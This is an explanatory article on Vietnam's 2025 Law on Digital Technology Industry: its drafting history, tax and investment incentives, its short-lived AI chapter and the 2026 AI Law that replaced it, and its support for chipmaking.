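# Vietnam's 2025 Law on Digital Technology Industry and its provisions on AI and chips

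## What the law is and how it takes effect

Vietnam's Digital Technology Industry Law promotes the making and selling of digital products and services, from microchips and network equipment to software and data processing. The National Assembly, the country's parliament, passed it on 14 June 2025 as Law No. 71/2025/QH15, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law also has short chapters on semiconductors, artificial intelligence (AI) and digital assets (property that exists as digital data). A separate AI Law replaced the AI chapter two months after it took effect.

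Most of Vietnam's *Law on the Digital Technology Industry* (National Assembly of Vietnam, 2025) concerns state support. Article 4, on state policy, commits the state to research funding, training, favourable terms on land, credit and tax, and public orders for digital products. Only about ten of the 51 articles put duties on private companies. Article 26, for instance, forbids suppliers from obstructing customers who want to store their own data or move it to a competitor's product. Article 35 requires organisations in the industry to update a state database every quarter. Article 12 prohibits some acts in broad terms, such as using digital products to break the law, but the law sets no fines of its own.

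The 51 articles fall into six chapters:

- Chapter I (Articles 1–12) defines terms, divides the work among state bodies, names the sources of money and lists prohibited acts.
- Chapter II (Articles 13–35), by far the longest, covers support for research, staff, infrastructure, investment and startups, along with public purchasing and data.
- Chapter III (Articles 36–40) adds support for companies that design or make chips and for their suppliers.
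- Chapter IV (Articles 41–45) held the principles and duties for AI.
- Chapter V (Articles 46–48) defines digital assets and leaves their detailed regulation to the Government.
- Chapter VI (Articles 49–51) amends older laws, fixes the starting dates and provides for the transition.

Only the Vietnamese text of the law is binding, and English translations of these articles differ, sometimes in ways that matter. The Official Gazette translation defines a digital technology enterprise as one that makes digital products "or" provides digital services. A second translation, the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) on the website of the technology park Quang Trung Software City, uses "and", which would exclude a company that does only one of the two. The translations also differ on whether the spending of certain budget funds must follow the law on public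 investment or the law on investment, which are separate statutes.

### From the 2006 law to the vote

Vietnam had earlier promoted this sector under its 2006 Law on Information Technology. Article 49 of the new law repealed that law's provisions on the information technology industry, namely four definitions and two sections of its third chapter. Article 3 describes the digital technology industry as the next step in the development of the information technology industry. Article 51 turned existing information technology parks into "concentrated digital technology zones" without requiring a new application.

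The Ministry of Information and Communications wrote the early drafts of the law. In March 2025 it merged into the Ministry of Science and Technology, which finished the drafting and now administers the law.

Draft 4.0 went to the Government in August 2024. The copy on VIBonline (2024), a website that publishes draft laws for businesses to comment on, defines digital technology as information technology plus a list of newer technologies, including AI, cloud computing and blockchain (the shared ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies). A side-by-side comparison on VIBonline (2024) shows that the Government's September version kept a list but dropped blockchain. The enacted Article 3 has no list and instead defines digital technology by function, as the methods, processes and tools for producing, sending, collecting, processing, storing and exchanging information and digital data, and for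 digitising the real world. New inventions can therefore come under the law without an amendment. The drawback is that the definition is very broad, since almost any electronic device does some of these things.

The National Assembly first debated the bill in plenary at its eighth session, in late 2024. Báo Kon Tum's *Quốc hội thảo luận dự án Luật Công nghiệp công nghệ số* gives the bill's purpose as putting Communist Party policy into law and making the industry a large contributor to the economy. The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, issued the best-known statement of that policy slightly later, on 22 December 2024, as Resolution 57 on breakthroughs in science, technology, innovation and digital transformation. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam Passes First-Ever Law on Digital Technology Industry* describes the law as aligned with Resolution 57 and with Resolution 68, on the private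 sector. That is fair for the final text, but the bill cannot have originated in Resolution 57, because it was already before the National Assembly when the Politburo adopted the resolution.

Deputies were still trimming the bill in spring 2025. The contents list of the April draft, which Bình Phước province posted online, includes separate articles on refurbishing digital products and on a special mechanism for state orders. In the final law, refurbishing is a phrase in Article 32, and state orders take up one clause of Article 31.

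The most consequential argument was about tax. Thanh Duy (2025) reported in *National Assembly delegates from Nghe An discuss the draft Law* that, in the debate of 9 May 2025, Nguyen Van Chi, deputy head of the Economic and Financial Committee, objected that the bill contained its own rules on corporate income tax. The bill would have halved that tax for 15 years for qualifying chip design projects and let companies deduct 150% of their spending on factories, production lines and machinery, or 200% if they were small or medium-sized.

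Chi objected that spending on factories and machinery is investment in fixed assets, whereas the new corporate income tax bill, then before the same session, allowed extra deductions only for research and development. Chi also objected that each bill provided that it would prevail over any conflicting law, which left no way to resolve a conflict between the two. Chi sided with the drafters of the tax bill, who wanted all tax incentives to be in the tax laws.

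The enacted law largely follows that view. It contains no corporate tax rate and no extra deduction for factories. Article 16 mentions a larger deduction for research spending, to be applied according to the law on corporate income tax. The law spells out only one tax break, an exemption from personal income tax for some highly qualified staff. Article 49 creates it by amending the Personal Income Tax Law, so this exemption is also in a tax statute. The clause on precedence stayed in as Article 50(3).

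The final vote was lopsided: 441 of the 445 deputies voting were in favour, according to VNA, the state news agency.

Officials and the press have since described Vietnam as the first country with a standalone law on the digital technology industry. Doanh nghiệp Hội nhập's *Government's plan to implement Law on Digital Technology Industry approved* (2025) attributes the claim to the Ministry of Science and Technology, and Vietnam Briefing repeats it as fact, but neither compares Vietnam with other countries. Other accounts linked to the ministry are milder. VietNamNet's report on the ministry's press conference of 27 June 2025 calls Vietnam "one of the first countries" to legislate in detail on AI and digital assets. A caption in *Phát triển công nghiệp công nghệ số*, an article by a ministry official (Lê, 2025), calls Vietnam one of the pioneers in passing such a law. The milder wording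 is safer because many countries subsidise chips and software by statute, and whether Vietnam came first depends mostly on how narrowly one defines the category.

All three news accounts also connect the law with a goal of 150,000 digital technology companies by 2035, but none of the law's 51 articles contains that number.

### Why so many articles point elsewhere

Vietnam makes rules at several levels. At the top, the Communist Party, the country's only legal party, sets direction through resolutions, which are not legislation but which state bodies cite as grounds for their actions. For example, the Prime Minister's *Decision Approving the Programme on development of the digital technology industry* (2026), known as Decision 840, cites Resolution 57 alongside three statutes. The National Assembly passes laws. The Government adds detail to these laws by decree, and individual ministers issue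 circulars on narrower or more technical points. The Prime Minister approves programmes and national strategies by decision. Each province has an elected People's Council, which controls the local budget, and a People's Committee, which runs the administration.

The Digital Technology Industry Law uses every one of the state layers, and it also sends the reader sideways to other laws. Suppose a company wants to make network routers in Vietnam and hopes for the stronger incentives:

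1. Article 14 gives three alternative tests for a "key" digital product, one of which is strong domestic demand combined with high added value. Passing a test is not enough, because the product must also be on a list that the Minister of Science and Technology issues.
2. If routers are on the list, Article 28 puts their manufacture among the specially favoured sectors, the higher of two incentive classes under investment law.
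3. The value of that status depends on other statutes. The corporate income tax law fixes the tax, the land law fixes any relief on rent, and the customs law governs faster treatment at the border.
4. Article 28 also promises direct support for the cost of buildings and machinery, but from the local budget. The province's People's Council has to set the conditions and amounts first.

The company needs seven texts to work out what it will get, starting with the Digital Technology Industry Law. This arrangement keeps tax rules in one place, as Chi wanted. It also means that the National Assembly can raise or cut an incentive by amending only the tax law, and that the same factory may receive different cash support in different provinces.

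A company with a very large project can obtain a 5% tax rate for 37 years only if the investment and tax laws provide for it. VietNamNet's report of the June press conference lists this rate among the benefits of the Law on Digital Technology Industry, but the law does not contain it.

### The order in which the rules arrived

The law came into force in stages, and the rules beneath it followed over almost a year.

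| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 June 2025 | The National Assembly passes the law |
| 1 July 2025 | Articles 11, 28 and 29 take effect: funding sources, investment incentives and support for startups |
| October and November 2025 | The Ministry of Science and Technology issues circulars under the law |
| 31 December 2025 | The Government issues Decree 353, with detailed rules under the law, and Decree 354, on concentrated digital technology zones |
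| 1 January 2026 | The rest of the law takes effect |
| 1 March 2026 | The AI Law takes effect and replaces Chapter IV |
| 13 May 2026 | The Prime Minister approves the development programme in Decision 840 |

The three articles that started early deal with money, but they could not take full effect on their own. Article 28 favours "key" digital products, but Article 14, which defines those products and lets the Minister list them, took effect only in January 2026. For the first six months, the early start therefore helped activities that Article 28 names directly, such as software production and chip design, more than it helped key products.

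The Government had planned to move faster. Under the implementation plan that Doanh nghiệp Hội nhập reported in September 2025, the Ministry of Science and Technology was to submit its two draft decrees before 30 September and have five circulars in force on 1 January 2026. The Ministry of Finance was to submit a draft decree on digital assets by the same September deadline. The science ministry's two decrees came out the day before the law took full effect. The development programme was due before the end of 2025, but the Prime Minister approved it more than four months late. Article 9 provides much of the promised support through that programme, with funding from the sources named in Article 11.

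### Two years to settle conflicts with older laws

Because the Digital Technology Industry Law relies so heavily on other laws, it will run into gaps and contradictions. Under Article 50(3), it prevails if another law or National Assembly resolution has different provisions on the same matter, but a company may always choose more favourable treatment offered by another text. This rule applies only when two provisions differ, so it does not help when the Digital Technology Industry Law grants an incentive "in accordance with" the land law and the land law has no suitable procedure.

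Article 51(2) allows the Government to issue legal documents removing obstacles that existing laws and resolutions create for the industry, until the National Assembly or its Standing Committee, which acts between sessions, amends those laws and resolutions. This power lasts for two years from the law's effective date, until the end of 2027. It is unusual because a decree normally ranks below a law and cannot change what the law requires, but this provision in effect lets the Government work around a statute before parliament has amended it.

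The limits are fairly loose. The obstacle must concern the development of the digital technology industry, a term that Article 3 defines broadly. The Government must report periodically to the Standing Committee, and it must report cases that involve a law or a National Assembly resolution to the full National Assembly at its next session. It does not need approval from either body beforehand. The clause also leaves unclear whether a measure issued in late 2027, for example, lapses when the two years end or stays in force until parliament amends the underlying law. The difference could be large for a company that builds a factory relying on such a measure.

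The permanent solution is to amend the other laws. Decision 840 calls for the ministries to review specialised regulations regularly and propose changes to bring them into line with this law. The first task in the decision's annex, Thủ tướng Chính phủ's *Danh mục các nhiệm vụ, giải pháp thực hiện chương trình* (2026), is a review of the law and related statutes from 2026 to 2030. It is assigned to the Ministry of Science and Technology, working with the Ministry of Justice, other ministries and the provinces. The review may still be running three years after the Government's power under Article 51(2) has expired.

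## The AI chapter and the AI law that replaced it

Chapter IV of the Digital Technology Industry Law applied for 59 days, from 1 January to 28 February 2026, before the AI Law replaced it. Companies that ran AI systems in those two months had to follow the chapter's five articles. The AI Law kept some of the chapter's ideas, dropped others and brought back a few that lawmakers had cut from earlier drafts.

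### What the five articles required

The National Assembly of Vietnam set out seven principles in Article 41:

- AI should serve human prosperity and happiness, give fair access without discrimination, and respect human rights and national values.
- It should be transparent, accountable and explainable, and must not exceed human control.
- It must be safe and secure against cyber threats.
- It must comply with the laws on data and personal data.
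- People must be able to control its algorithms and models.
- The risks must stay under control throughout the system's life.
- It must comply with consumer protection law and other relevant laws.

The principles on data and consumer law only repeated duties that companies already had. The chapter also required that AI not exceed human control, but it did not define control or offer a way to test for it. The rule applied equally to film recommendation systems and autonomous agents.

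Article 43 treated an AI system as high-risk if, in certain uses, it could seriously harm people's health or rights, the public interest, or social order and safety. It excluded systems that perform specific tasks with a limited scope of impact, systems that help people optimise the results of their work, and systems that check finished human work for errors without replacing human decisions. The second exclusion was very wide, arguably covering a program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor and much of the AI software that businesses buy. Only the third required that the system not replace human decisions.

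The same article created a category of "AI systems with significant impacts", meaning multi-purpose systems with many users, many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and a large volume of data. A popular general chatbot is an example. The chapter gave no figures for users, parameters or data. It directed the Government to write detailed requirements for such systems but did not expressly direct anyone to set the thresholds.

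Those requirements were to cover technical standards, record-keeping and transparency, data governance, supervision, cybersecurity and "other necessary requirements". Article 44 also required systems that interact directly with people to tell them that they were dealing with AI, unless this was already clear. AI-made products on a list from the Minister of Science and Technology had to carry a mark that people or machines could recognise.

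Article 45 divided these duties among three groups. Developers had to follow only the principles. Providers, which put a system on the market under their own brand, also had to give the notices, apply the marks and meet the Article 43 requirements for high-risk systems and those with significant impacts. Deployers, which manage a system in use, had to meet the Article 43 requirements but did not have to give notices or apply marks. They had to follow all the principles except the one about controlling algorithms and models, which makes sense because a hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for example, usually cannot change the model inside it.

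### How the drafts shrank

The earlier drafts put more duties into the law itself. Under the October 2024 draft, AI was not to "replace" humans or exceed their control, and every digital technology product made by AI needed a label, which could have included any document or image produced with a chatbot's help. The March 2025 revision, which VIBonline compares with the October draft, removed the words about replacement and limited the labels to products on a ministerial list.

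Developers had the heaviest duties in the October draft. They had to assess safety risks before supplying a system, check it regularly for vulnerabilities, keep logs and improve the quality of their training data. The March revision kept these duties but exempted developers of open-source systems.

The April 2025 draft, posted on the Bình Phước website, moved most of the specific duties to providers and deployers. Providers had to assess and manage risks, monitor safety and set up a way to handle requests from the people concerned. Deployers had to ensure human oversight. The draft also raised the threshold for high-risk systems from harm to "serious" harm, introduced the notice to users, and measured a system's size by its number of parameters instead of the computing power used to train it.

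The chapter enacted in June no longer contained most of the specific duties. It had no express duty to assess risk, ensure human oversight or answer complaints, and it no longer gave ordinary users any duties. It also dropped two principles, on responsible innovation and on saving energy. Instead, it relied on the remaining general principles and referred to requirements that the Government would write later.

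This approach is defensible because technical requirements go out of date quickly and the Government can amend a decree faster than parliament can amend a law. But a duty to assess a system's risks before selling it hardly depends on technical detail, so it could have applied from the first day.

### What applied on 1 January 2026

Three parts of the AI rules could apply without further legislation. Article 12(6) prohibited using AI to infringe on national security, public order or people's rights, or to undermine "fine customs and traditions". The other two were the principles of Article 41 and the duty to tell people that they were dealing with AI. Only this duty was precise enough for an inspector to check easily, and it carried no fine.

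The rest depended on other texts. Decree 353 does not cover Article 43, so it left the requirements for high-risk systems and systems with significant impacts undefined. There is no sign that, before the chapter lapsed, the Government issued another decree to define them or the minister issued the list of products that needed marks.

The timing probably explains this. The National Assembly passed the AI Law on 10 December 2025, 22 days before Chapter IV took effect, and any decree under Article 43 would have lost its legal basis within two months. The National Assembly could have postponed the chapter but let it take effect.

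### Why Vietnam wrote a second law

Lawyers' views of the AI provisions changed during 2025. In January, Tilleke & Gibbins' *AI Regulations Come into Focus in Vietnam's Draft Law* (2025) described the draft as a significant step towards comprehensive regulation of digital technologies. Later in the year, Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* said that the enacted law put Vietnam among the first in its region to legislate specifically on AI, but that this did not seem sufficient, since the Ministry of Science and Technology, which had finished drafting the first law, was already working on a second.

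The AI Law gives no reason for replacing the chapter so soon, but its contents suggest two. The chapter's main duties had no effect without a decree, and its five articles, in a law on industrial promotion, left little room for rules on accident reports, compensation or inspections. The AI Law has 35 articles, which also provide for a national AI fund, shared computing infrastructure and an ethics framework, so it is partly a development programme.

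Companies had little time to comment on the draft. LuatVietnam (2025), a legal database company that runs an AI legal assistant, had prepared its comments by 15 October 2025. It was unsure how to classify the risk of a system that explains the law, and who would be responsible for the system's answers. It asked for more flexible checks before launch, to avoid delaying new products, and for more specific rules on labels. The enacted law partly meets the first request, because providers classify their own systems and can assess many high-risk ones themselves. It leaves the form of labels to the Government.

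Rajah & Tann's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act had considerable influence on the AI Law, which takes many concepts directly from it. The AI Law's provider and deployer roles and its checks on high-risk systems support that view. But the AI Law omits the EU act's ban on social scoring and its separate rules for general-purpose AI models. The repealed chapter was closer to the EU act on general-purpose AI than the AI Law is, because it had a category for systems with significant impacts.

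### What the repeal removed

Article 33 of the AI Law repeals Chapter IV and four other provisions of the 2025 law: the definition of an AI system in Article 3(9), the AI policy in Article 4(7), the prohibition in Article 12(6), and an item in Article 34(2) on the contents of the state's industry database.

The official English text has an error in the last of these. VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the translation on the Government's news site, names "Point d" of Article 34(2), which concerns digital technology zones. The Vietnamese text from LuatVietnam (2025) has "điểm đ", the item on high-risk AI systems, systems with significant impacts and marked AI products. In Vietnamese, đ is a separate letter that follows d, and translators usually write it as "dd", as LuatVietnam's own English translation does. The zones therefore stay in the database.

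The repeal removed the 2025 law's definition of "AI systems", but Article 1 still lists AI within the law's scope, and several incentives still apply to these systems. The AI Law's definition is very similar and will probably be used instead, although it formally applies only within that law. Under Article 20 of the AI Law, AI companies are to receive the highest incentives available under several other laws, including the 2025 law.

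### The two laws compared

| | Chapter IV of the 2025 law | AI Law |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Seven, including that AI must not exceed human control | Four, including that AI must not replace human authority and responsibility |
| Risk classes | High-risk systems, with three exceptions | High, medium and low risk, with no listed exceptions |
| Large multi-purpose systems | A separate category | No separate category |
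| Notices to users | Required unless the use of AI is clear | Required unless the law provides otherwise |
| Marks and labels | Only for products on a ministerial list | Machine-readable marks on AI-made audio, images and video; visible labels on imitations of real people or events |
| Checks before use | Left to a decree | Self-classification for all systems; conformity assessment for high-risk ones |
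| Serious incidents | No reporting duty | Report to the authorities through a national portal |
| Compensation | No special rule | The deployer of a high-risk system pays even if everyone followed the rules |

Two ideas from the October 2024 draft returned in the AI Law's principles. The first, that AI must not replace people, was narrowed to a rule that AI must not replace their authority and responsibility. The second is concern for energy use and the environment. The AI Law also explains human control better than the chapter did. People must be able to oversee a system and intervene in its decisions, and Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them to allow this.

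The medium-risk class covers systems that could confuse or manipulate users who do not realise they are dealing with AI or looking at its output. A general chatbot with millions of users would probably belong here, unless its possible harms made it high-risk. The number of users is one criterion for classification under Article 9, but size alone no longer triggers any duties. This is a loss if the main worry is a single model that many other products depend on, though the old category had no thresholds or requirements and so never constrained anyone.

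A provider must classify its system before use and, if the risk is medium or high, prepare a file and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology. A high-risk system must also pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the law's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, logs and human oversight. A registered or recognised outside body must carry out this check for some systems on a list from the Prime Minister, but the provider may do it for the others.

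The compensation rule could be the most expensive for businesses. Under Article 29, if a high-risk system causes damage despite being managed and used properly, the deployer must compensate the victim. The exceptions are damage caused entirely by the victim's intentional fault and, in most cases, force majeure and emergencies. VGP's English text allows the deployer to recover the money from the provider or developer "subject to any agreement between the parties", which suggests a right that a contract may limit. But the Vietnamese text reads "nếu có thỏa thuận giữa các bên" ("if there is an agreement between the parties"), so a deployer without an agreement may have to bear the whole cost.

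The AI Law requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to give affected people general information about how the system works, but no article entitles those people to an explanation of their own case or to human review. Like the 2025 law, it exempts activities that serve only national defence or security, where an error can do the most harm to an individual.

### The implementing rules of 2026

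The AI Law also depended on further rules, but this time most of them were issued. Decree 142, in force from 1 May 2026, gives details on many of the law's articles. According to Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, Article 15 of the decree requires providers of high-risk systems to maintain a risk management system suited to the purpose, scale and risk of each product. Nhan Dan's *Artificial intelligence included in the list of 20 national databases* reports that Decision 11, of 28 March, added a national AI database to the list of official national databases.

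The Prime Minister's list of high-risk systems followed on 30 June in Decision 33, which took effect on 15 August. Vietnam Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* reports that the list has 46 entries. Nguyen (2026), in *List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems promulgated*, gives the six sectors as education, ethnic and religious affairs, healthcare, banking, transport and the judicial sector. The compliance software company AesirX, in *Decision 33 High-Risk AI List*, counts 31 of the 46 entries under transport. The website Southeast Asia Connect mentions automated credit decisions, some medical and surgical uses, the assessment of learners, biometric identification in certain legal proceedings, and highly autonomous vehicles or traffic control.

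The list may not cover every high-risk system. Article 9 defines these systems by the harm they could do and does not mention a list. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Introduces Sectoral List of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) treats the list as exclusive, while Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) describes a classification that can rest on various factors, including potential harm. If the list is exclusive, software that ranks job applicants would not face the strictest duties, because it does not obviously belong to any of the six sectors, even though it can plainly damage people's interests.

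The rules also arrived too late for some providers. The AI Law gives extra time only to systems operating before 1 March 2026, so a company that launched a system in April had to classify it at once, without the decree or the list.

### A credit-scoring system under both laws

Suppose a software company launches a credit-scoring system under its own brand on 15 January 2026. A bank uses it to rate loan applicants and automatically rejects anyone below a certain score. The software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

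Under Chapter IV, an AI system that scored bank applicants and made the decisions itself was probably high-risk, because a wrongful refusal can seriously harm a person's interests. The company responsible for the system had only weak arguments against this classification. It could have argued that scoring is a specific task or that the system only helps bank staff, but the score affects many people and no employee makes the decision. Even if the company had accepted the classification, it would have had no detailed requirements to meet. It also owed applicants no notice if they never interacted with the system directly. Only a set of principles, including fairness and explainability, and the bank's duties under other laws, such as those on personal data, still applied.

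On 1 March the chapter lapsed and the AI Law took effect. Because the system was already running and is used in finance, Article 35 gives both companies 18 months to comply, until 1 September 2027. The system may continue to operate until then, unless the authorities find that it could cause serious damage and order the bank to suspend it or shut it down. Existing systems in healthcare and education have the same deadline, and most others have until 1 March 2027.

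The transition therefore leaves a gap in which the old principles no longer apply and most of the new duties are not yet due. For a year and a half, the AI Law's prohibitions and the threat of suspension are almost the only AI-specific limits on the system. The same gap affects chatbots that were running before March 2026. Their providers had to identify them as AI in January and February 2026, but need not do so again under the AI Law until March 2027, or September 2027 in the three favoured sectors.

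If Decision 33's entry on automated credit decisions covers the bank's use, the software company must complete the conformity assessment, notify the ministry and have its risk management, records and human oversight in place by 1 September 2027. The bank must be able to intervene in the system's decisions and must report serious incidents. A bank that used the score only to advise a loan officer would have to check whether the entry still applied.

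The bank may have to pay compensation before then. Article 35 postpones "compliance obligations", but it is unclear whether these include the bank's liability for damage under Article 29. The bank would be wise to agree now with the software company on who pays for a harmful error, because otherwise it may be unable to recover anything from the company.

If the company had launched the same product on 2 March, it would have had no grace period. The difference is hard to justify by risk, especially as the state is promoting this use of AI. The State Bank of Vietnam's *Việt Nam hướng đến nhóm 10 quốc gia dẫn đầu châu Á* reports that the country's AI strategy encourages automated credit scoring based on customer records, open data and third-party data.

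## Incentives and the semiconductor chapter

Article 28 of the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Digital Technology Industry 2025* (2025) sorts digital technology businesses into three levels of support based on what they make and, for the top level, how much they invest.

### The three levels

The law classes making any digital product or providing any digital service as a favoured sector. The specially favoured sectors are limited to key digital products and services, software, AI systems, AI data centres, and chips from research through to testing. A special incentive project is a single large investment in chips, key products or AI data centres that also meets the investment law's criteria. The Quang Trung Software City website's translation of the National Assembly text omits the word "special" from Article 28(2), wrongly merging the favoured and specially favoured sectors.

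The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Corporate Income Tax 2025* (2025) sets the tax rates. Most companies pay 20%, and those with a yearly turnover of up to VND 50 billion (about $1.9 million) pay 15% or 17%.

| | Favoured sector | Specially favoured sector | Special incentive project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced rate | 17% for 10 years | 10% for 15 years | As low as 5%, for up to 22.5 years, with a possible extension of up to 15 more |
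| Years free of tax | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 6 |
| Following years at half tax | Up to 4 | Up to 9 | Up to 13.5 |

The Prime Minister decides the terms of each special incentive project, so the figures for those projects are limits and not entitlements.

Vietnam changed its minimum investment thresholds in 2026. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Investment* (2025) took effect on 1 March, and the Government of Vietnam's *Decree 96/2026/ND-CP detailing the Law on Investment* (2026) followed on 31 March. A project in chips, key products or AI data centres must now have at least VND 6 trillion (about $230 million) in capital and spend at least that much within five years. Research centres and some digital infrastructure need VND 3 trillion, with VND 1 trillion spent within three years. Projects in other specially favoured sectors need VND 30 trillion, with VND 10 trillion spent within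 three years.

The Prime Minister considers the level of technology, technology transfer and the share of Vietnamese companies in the supply chain when choosing the terms. *Vietnam issues decree guiding implementation of Law on Investment* (2026), by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, notes that a project that spends too slowly loses its entitlement for the period concerned. Projects that had an investment certificate before 1 March 2026 cannot claim the new special incentives. Chip design formally qualifies, but few design firms will invest $230 million because they spend mostly on engineers and software licences.

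The digital law and the tax law list slightly different activities. The tax law gives the 17% rate to makers of ordinary digital products but does not mention ordinary digital services, so a company that digitises paper records for its customers is in a favoured sector but may still pay 20%. The list for the 10% rate includes software, chips and AI data centres but omits AI systems. AI developers will probably have to claim the rate as software producers, and most should qualify.

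The tax law also gives the full 10% package to new projects in any sector if they are in a concentrated digital technology zone. The record-digitising company could therefore get the same tax treatment as a chip factory by setting up a new project in a zone.

### Fifteen years of tax

A company that makes a taxable profit of 100 in each of the first 15 years of a new project pays 300 in total tax at the standard rate of 20%.

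A company that makes ordinary digital products and earns a taxable profit of 100 a year pays no tax for two years, 8.5 a year for the next four, 17 a year through year 10, and 20 a year after that. Its tax over 15 years totals 202. Without the reduced 17% rate, the often-described package of two tax-free years and four at half tax would bring the total to 220.

A chipmaker with a taxable profit of 100 a year would pay no corporate income tax for the first four years, 5 a year for the next nine and 10 a year for the last two, a total of 65 over 15 years. A special incentive project on the best possible terms would pay 22.5 on the same profit over the same period.

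Many real chip plants gain less than this because they lose money at first. The reduced rate runs from the first year with turnover, even if the plant makes no profit. The tax-free period starts with the first taxable profit, but no later than the fourth year of turnover. A plant that first makes a profit in its sixth year of turnover has already used two of its four tax-free years and five of its 15 years at 10%.

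PwC Vietnam's *New rules issued on the Law on Corporate Income Tax 2025* (2025) reports that the implementing decree of 15 December 2025 applies from the 2025 tax year, so the tax rules were in place before most of the digital law took effect.

### The global minimum tax

The largest investors lose most of this relief. Under an international agreement that Vietnam has applied since 2024, multinational groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million must pay an effective tax rate of at least 15% in each country. If the ordinary tax comes to less, Vietnam collects the difference.

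| Tax over 15 years on a yearly profit of 100 | Ordinary rules | With the 15% minimum |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 300 | 300 |
| Ordinary digital products | 202 | 258 |
| Chips | 65 | 225 |
| Special incentive project, best terms | 22.5 | 225 |

These figures don't include the minimum tax's deductions for wages and physical assets, which would reduce the tax owed by a company with large factories. Even so, the top level of relief has a design problem, because a company that can spend $230 million on one plant often belongs to a group large enough to owe the minimum tax, and such a group gains little or nothing from a rate of 5% instead of 10%.

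Vietnamese officials had identified the problem before the law was passed. According to Hanoi Times, a 2024 report by the Ministry of Planning and Investment criticized Vietnam for relying on tax and land rent reductions and offering no support for costs. The report's main example was Intel, which proposed a $3.3 billion chip project, asked for 15% of that amount in cash and then took the project to Poland. Intel cancelled the Polish plant in 2025, which weakens the example.

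Article 16 of Vietnam's Investment Law now requires the Government to establish an Investment Support Fund. Cost-support rules from the Government of Vietnam (2024) provide for yearly payments towards eligible costs and for help with the initial investment. A company that qualifies under several headings can claim support under each. Cash support also helps in years when a plant makes a loss, because a tax holiday is worth nothing then.

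### When two rules compete

Article 50(3) of the digital law gives a right to choose the most favourable treatment, which is useful in cities that have their own special rules. If a National Assembly resolution for Da Nang offers a longer land rent exemption than the general rules, a chip company there can take that exemption and keep its other benefits under the digital law.

The clause probably adds little on corporate tax. Under Article 12 of the tax law, that law prevails over any other law on corporate tax incentives, except the Law on the Capital, which covers Hanoi, and the National Assembly's special resolutions. The National Assembly passed both laws on the same day, so the usual preference for the later law does not settle which precedence clause applies. Tax officials will probably follow the tax law. An AI company refused the 10% rate would have only a weak argument under Article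 50(3), because Article 28 leaves tax incentives to tax law.

Other laws give investors firmer protection. The tax law lets a company choose the best of several tax incentives for the same income. Under Article 12 of the Investment Law, a project keeps its existing incentives if a later rule reduces them, unless the change is for reasons such as national security or environmental protection.

### Grants, customs and state contracts

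Chip, key-product and AI data centre projects are eligible for local grants under Article 28, and each People's Council sets the size of its grants. Under Article 29, startups can receive local funding for training, recruitment, research, trial production, advice and new technology, or apply to the national development programme instead.

A draft resolution in Ho Chi Minh City would cover up to 10% of the investment in a chip plant or AI data centre, capped at nearly $8 million per project, according to VOV World's *Ho Chi Minh City speeds up semiconductor development*. Chip design companies could recover all their testing costs, 70% of research and development spending and half of what they invest in equipment and technology.

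The ceiling makes the plant grant small. A $230 million project, the minimum for special incentives, would get about 3.5% of its cost. Intel's request would have come to almost $500 million, about 60 times the ceiling. The design grants could matter much more, because a young company may be unable to make its first chip without help with the cost of testing it. Companies cannot rely on these figures until the People's Council adopts them.

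Chip, key-product and AI data centre projects also get priority treatment at customs. The Investment Law allows import duty exemptions on equipment for favoured projects, and Article 16 of the digital law gives digital research the highest incentives available under science and innovation law. In People's Army Newspaper's *Vietnam to offer unprecedented incentives for digital tech companies*, Ministry of Science and Technology official Nguyen Khac Lich also mentioned a three-year waiver of land rent.

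Under Article 31, products that meet the science ministry's requirements get preference in public tenders, and agencies can award contracts for key national digital projects without open competition. For a small Vietnamese supplier, a first government customer may be worth more than a lower tax rate on profits it does not yet have. Both measures weaken competition, and the article contains no check of its own on price or quality.

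### Zones and skilled staff

Investors can build concentrated digital technology zones with public money, private money or through a public-private partnership. Provinces can also recognise existing areas as zones. Decree 354 sets out the details. For investment incentives, Article 24 classes zones as areas with extremely difficult socio-economic conditions, even if they are in a rich city, so they get the best location-based terms. The state may also help pay for roads, power, water and public transport to the zones.

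The law offers incentives to skilled workers as well as companies. Foreigners who qualify as "high-quality" digital staff get renewable five-year residence cards, and their spouses and children under 18 get cards valid for the same period. Vietnamese citizens who qualify can join the civil service without an examination.

As enacted, Article 49(3) also exempts the salaries of such staff from personal income tax for five years. The work must be in a zone, on a project to develop or make key products, chips or AI systems, or in training others for the industry. The five years run from the person's first contract with a Vietnamese employer. Read literally, this favours newcomers and people returning from abroad, and excludes an engineer who signed a first contract in Hanoi in 2018. The exemption may also depend on the current version of the Personal Income Tax Law.

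The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 353/2025/ND-CP measures to implement Law on Digital Technology Industry* (2025) decides who counts as high-quality. A person needs to meet only one of its tests, which include:

- earning, over the last two years, an average of at least five times GDP per head from digital work (three times for foreigners working in a developed country);
- running a digital company with a yearly revenue of at least VND 26 trillion (about $1 billion);
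- having graduated with distinction in the last three years from one of the world's top 500 universities, or with high distinction from one of Vietnam's top 50, in a digital subject;
- holding a doctorate and having at least three years' digital research or teaching experience at a top-500 university;
- having published an article in a top-quartile journal in the last five years.

The qualifying tests mostly measure pay and prestige, which are easy to verify. One journal article is enough to qualify, while a skilled technician on an ordinary wage has almost no way to do so, even though a packaging plant needs many technicians. Government officials at or above the rank of head of division also qualify if they work directly on digital policy or technology. The decree leaves application procedures to individual ministries and provinces, so an engineer may face different paperwork in different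 places.

### What Articles 36 to 40 add for chips

Chip companies already get most of their benefits from Article 28. The semiconductor chapter also covers the businesses around them. Article 38 lists six activities: research and development, making materials, making equipment and tools, design, manufacturing, and packaging and testing. Packaging means enclosing a finished chip and connecting it so that it can go on a circuit board.

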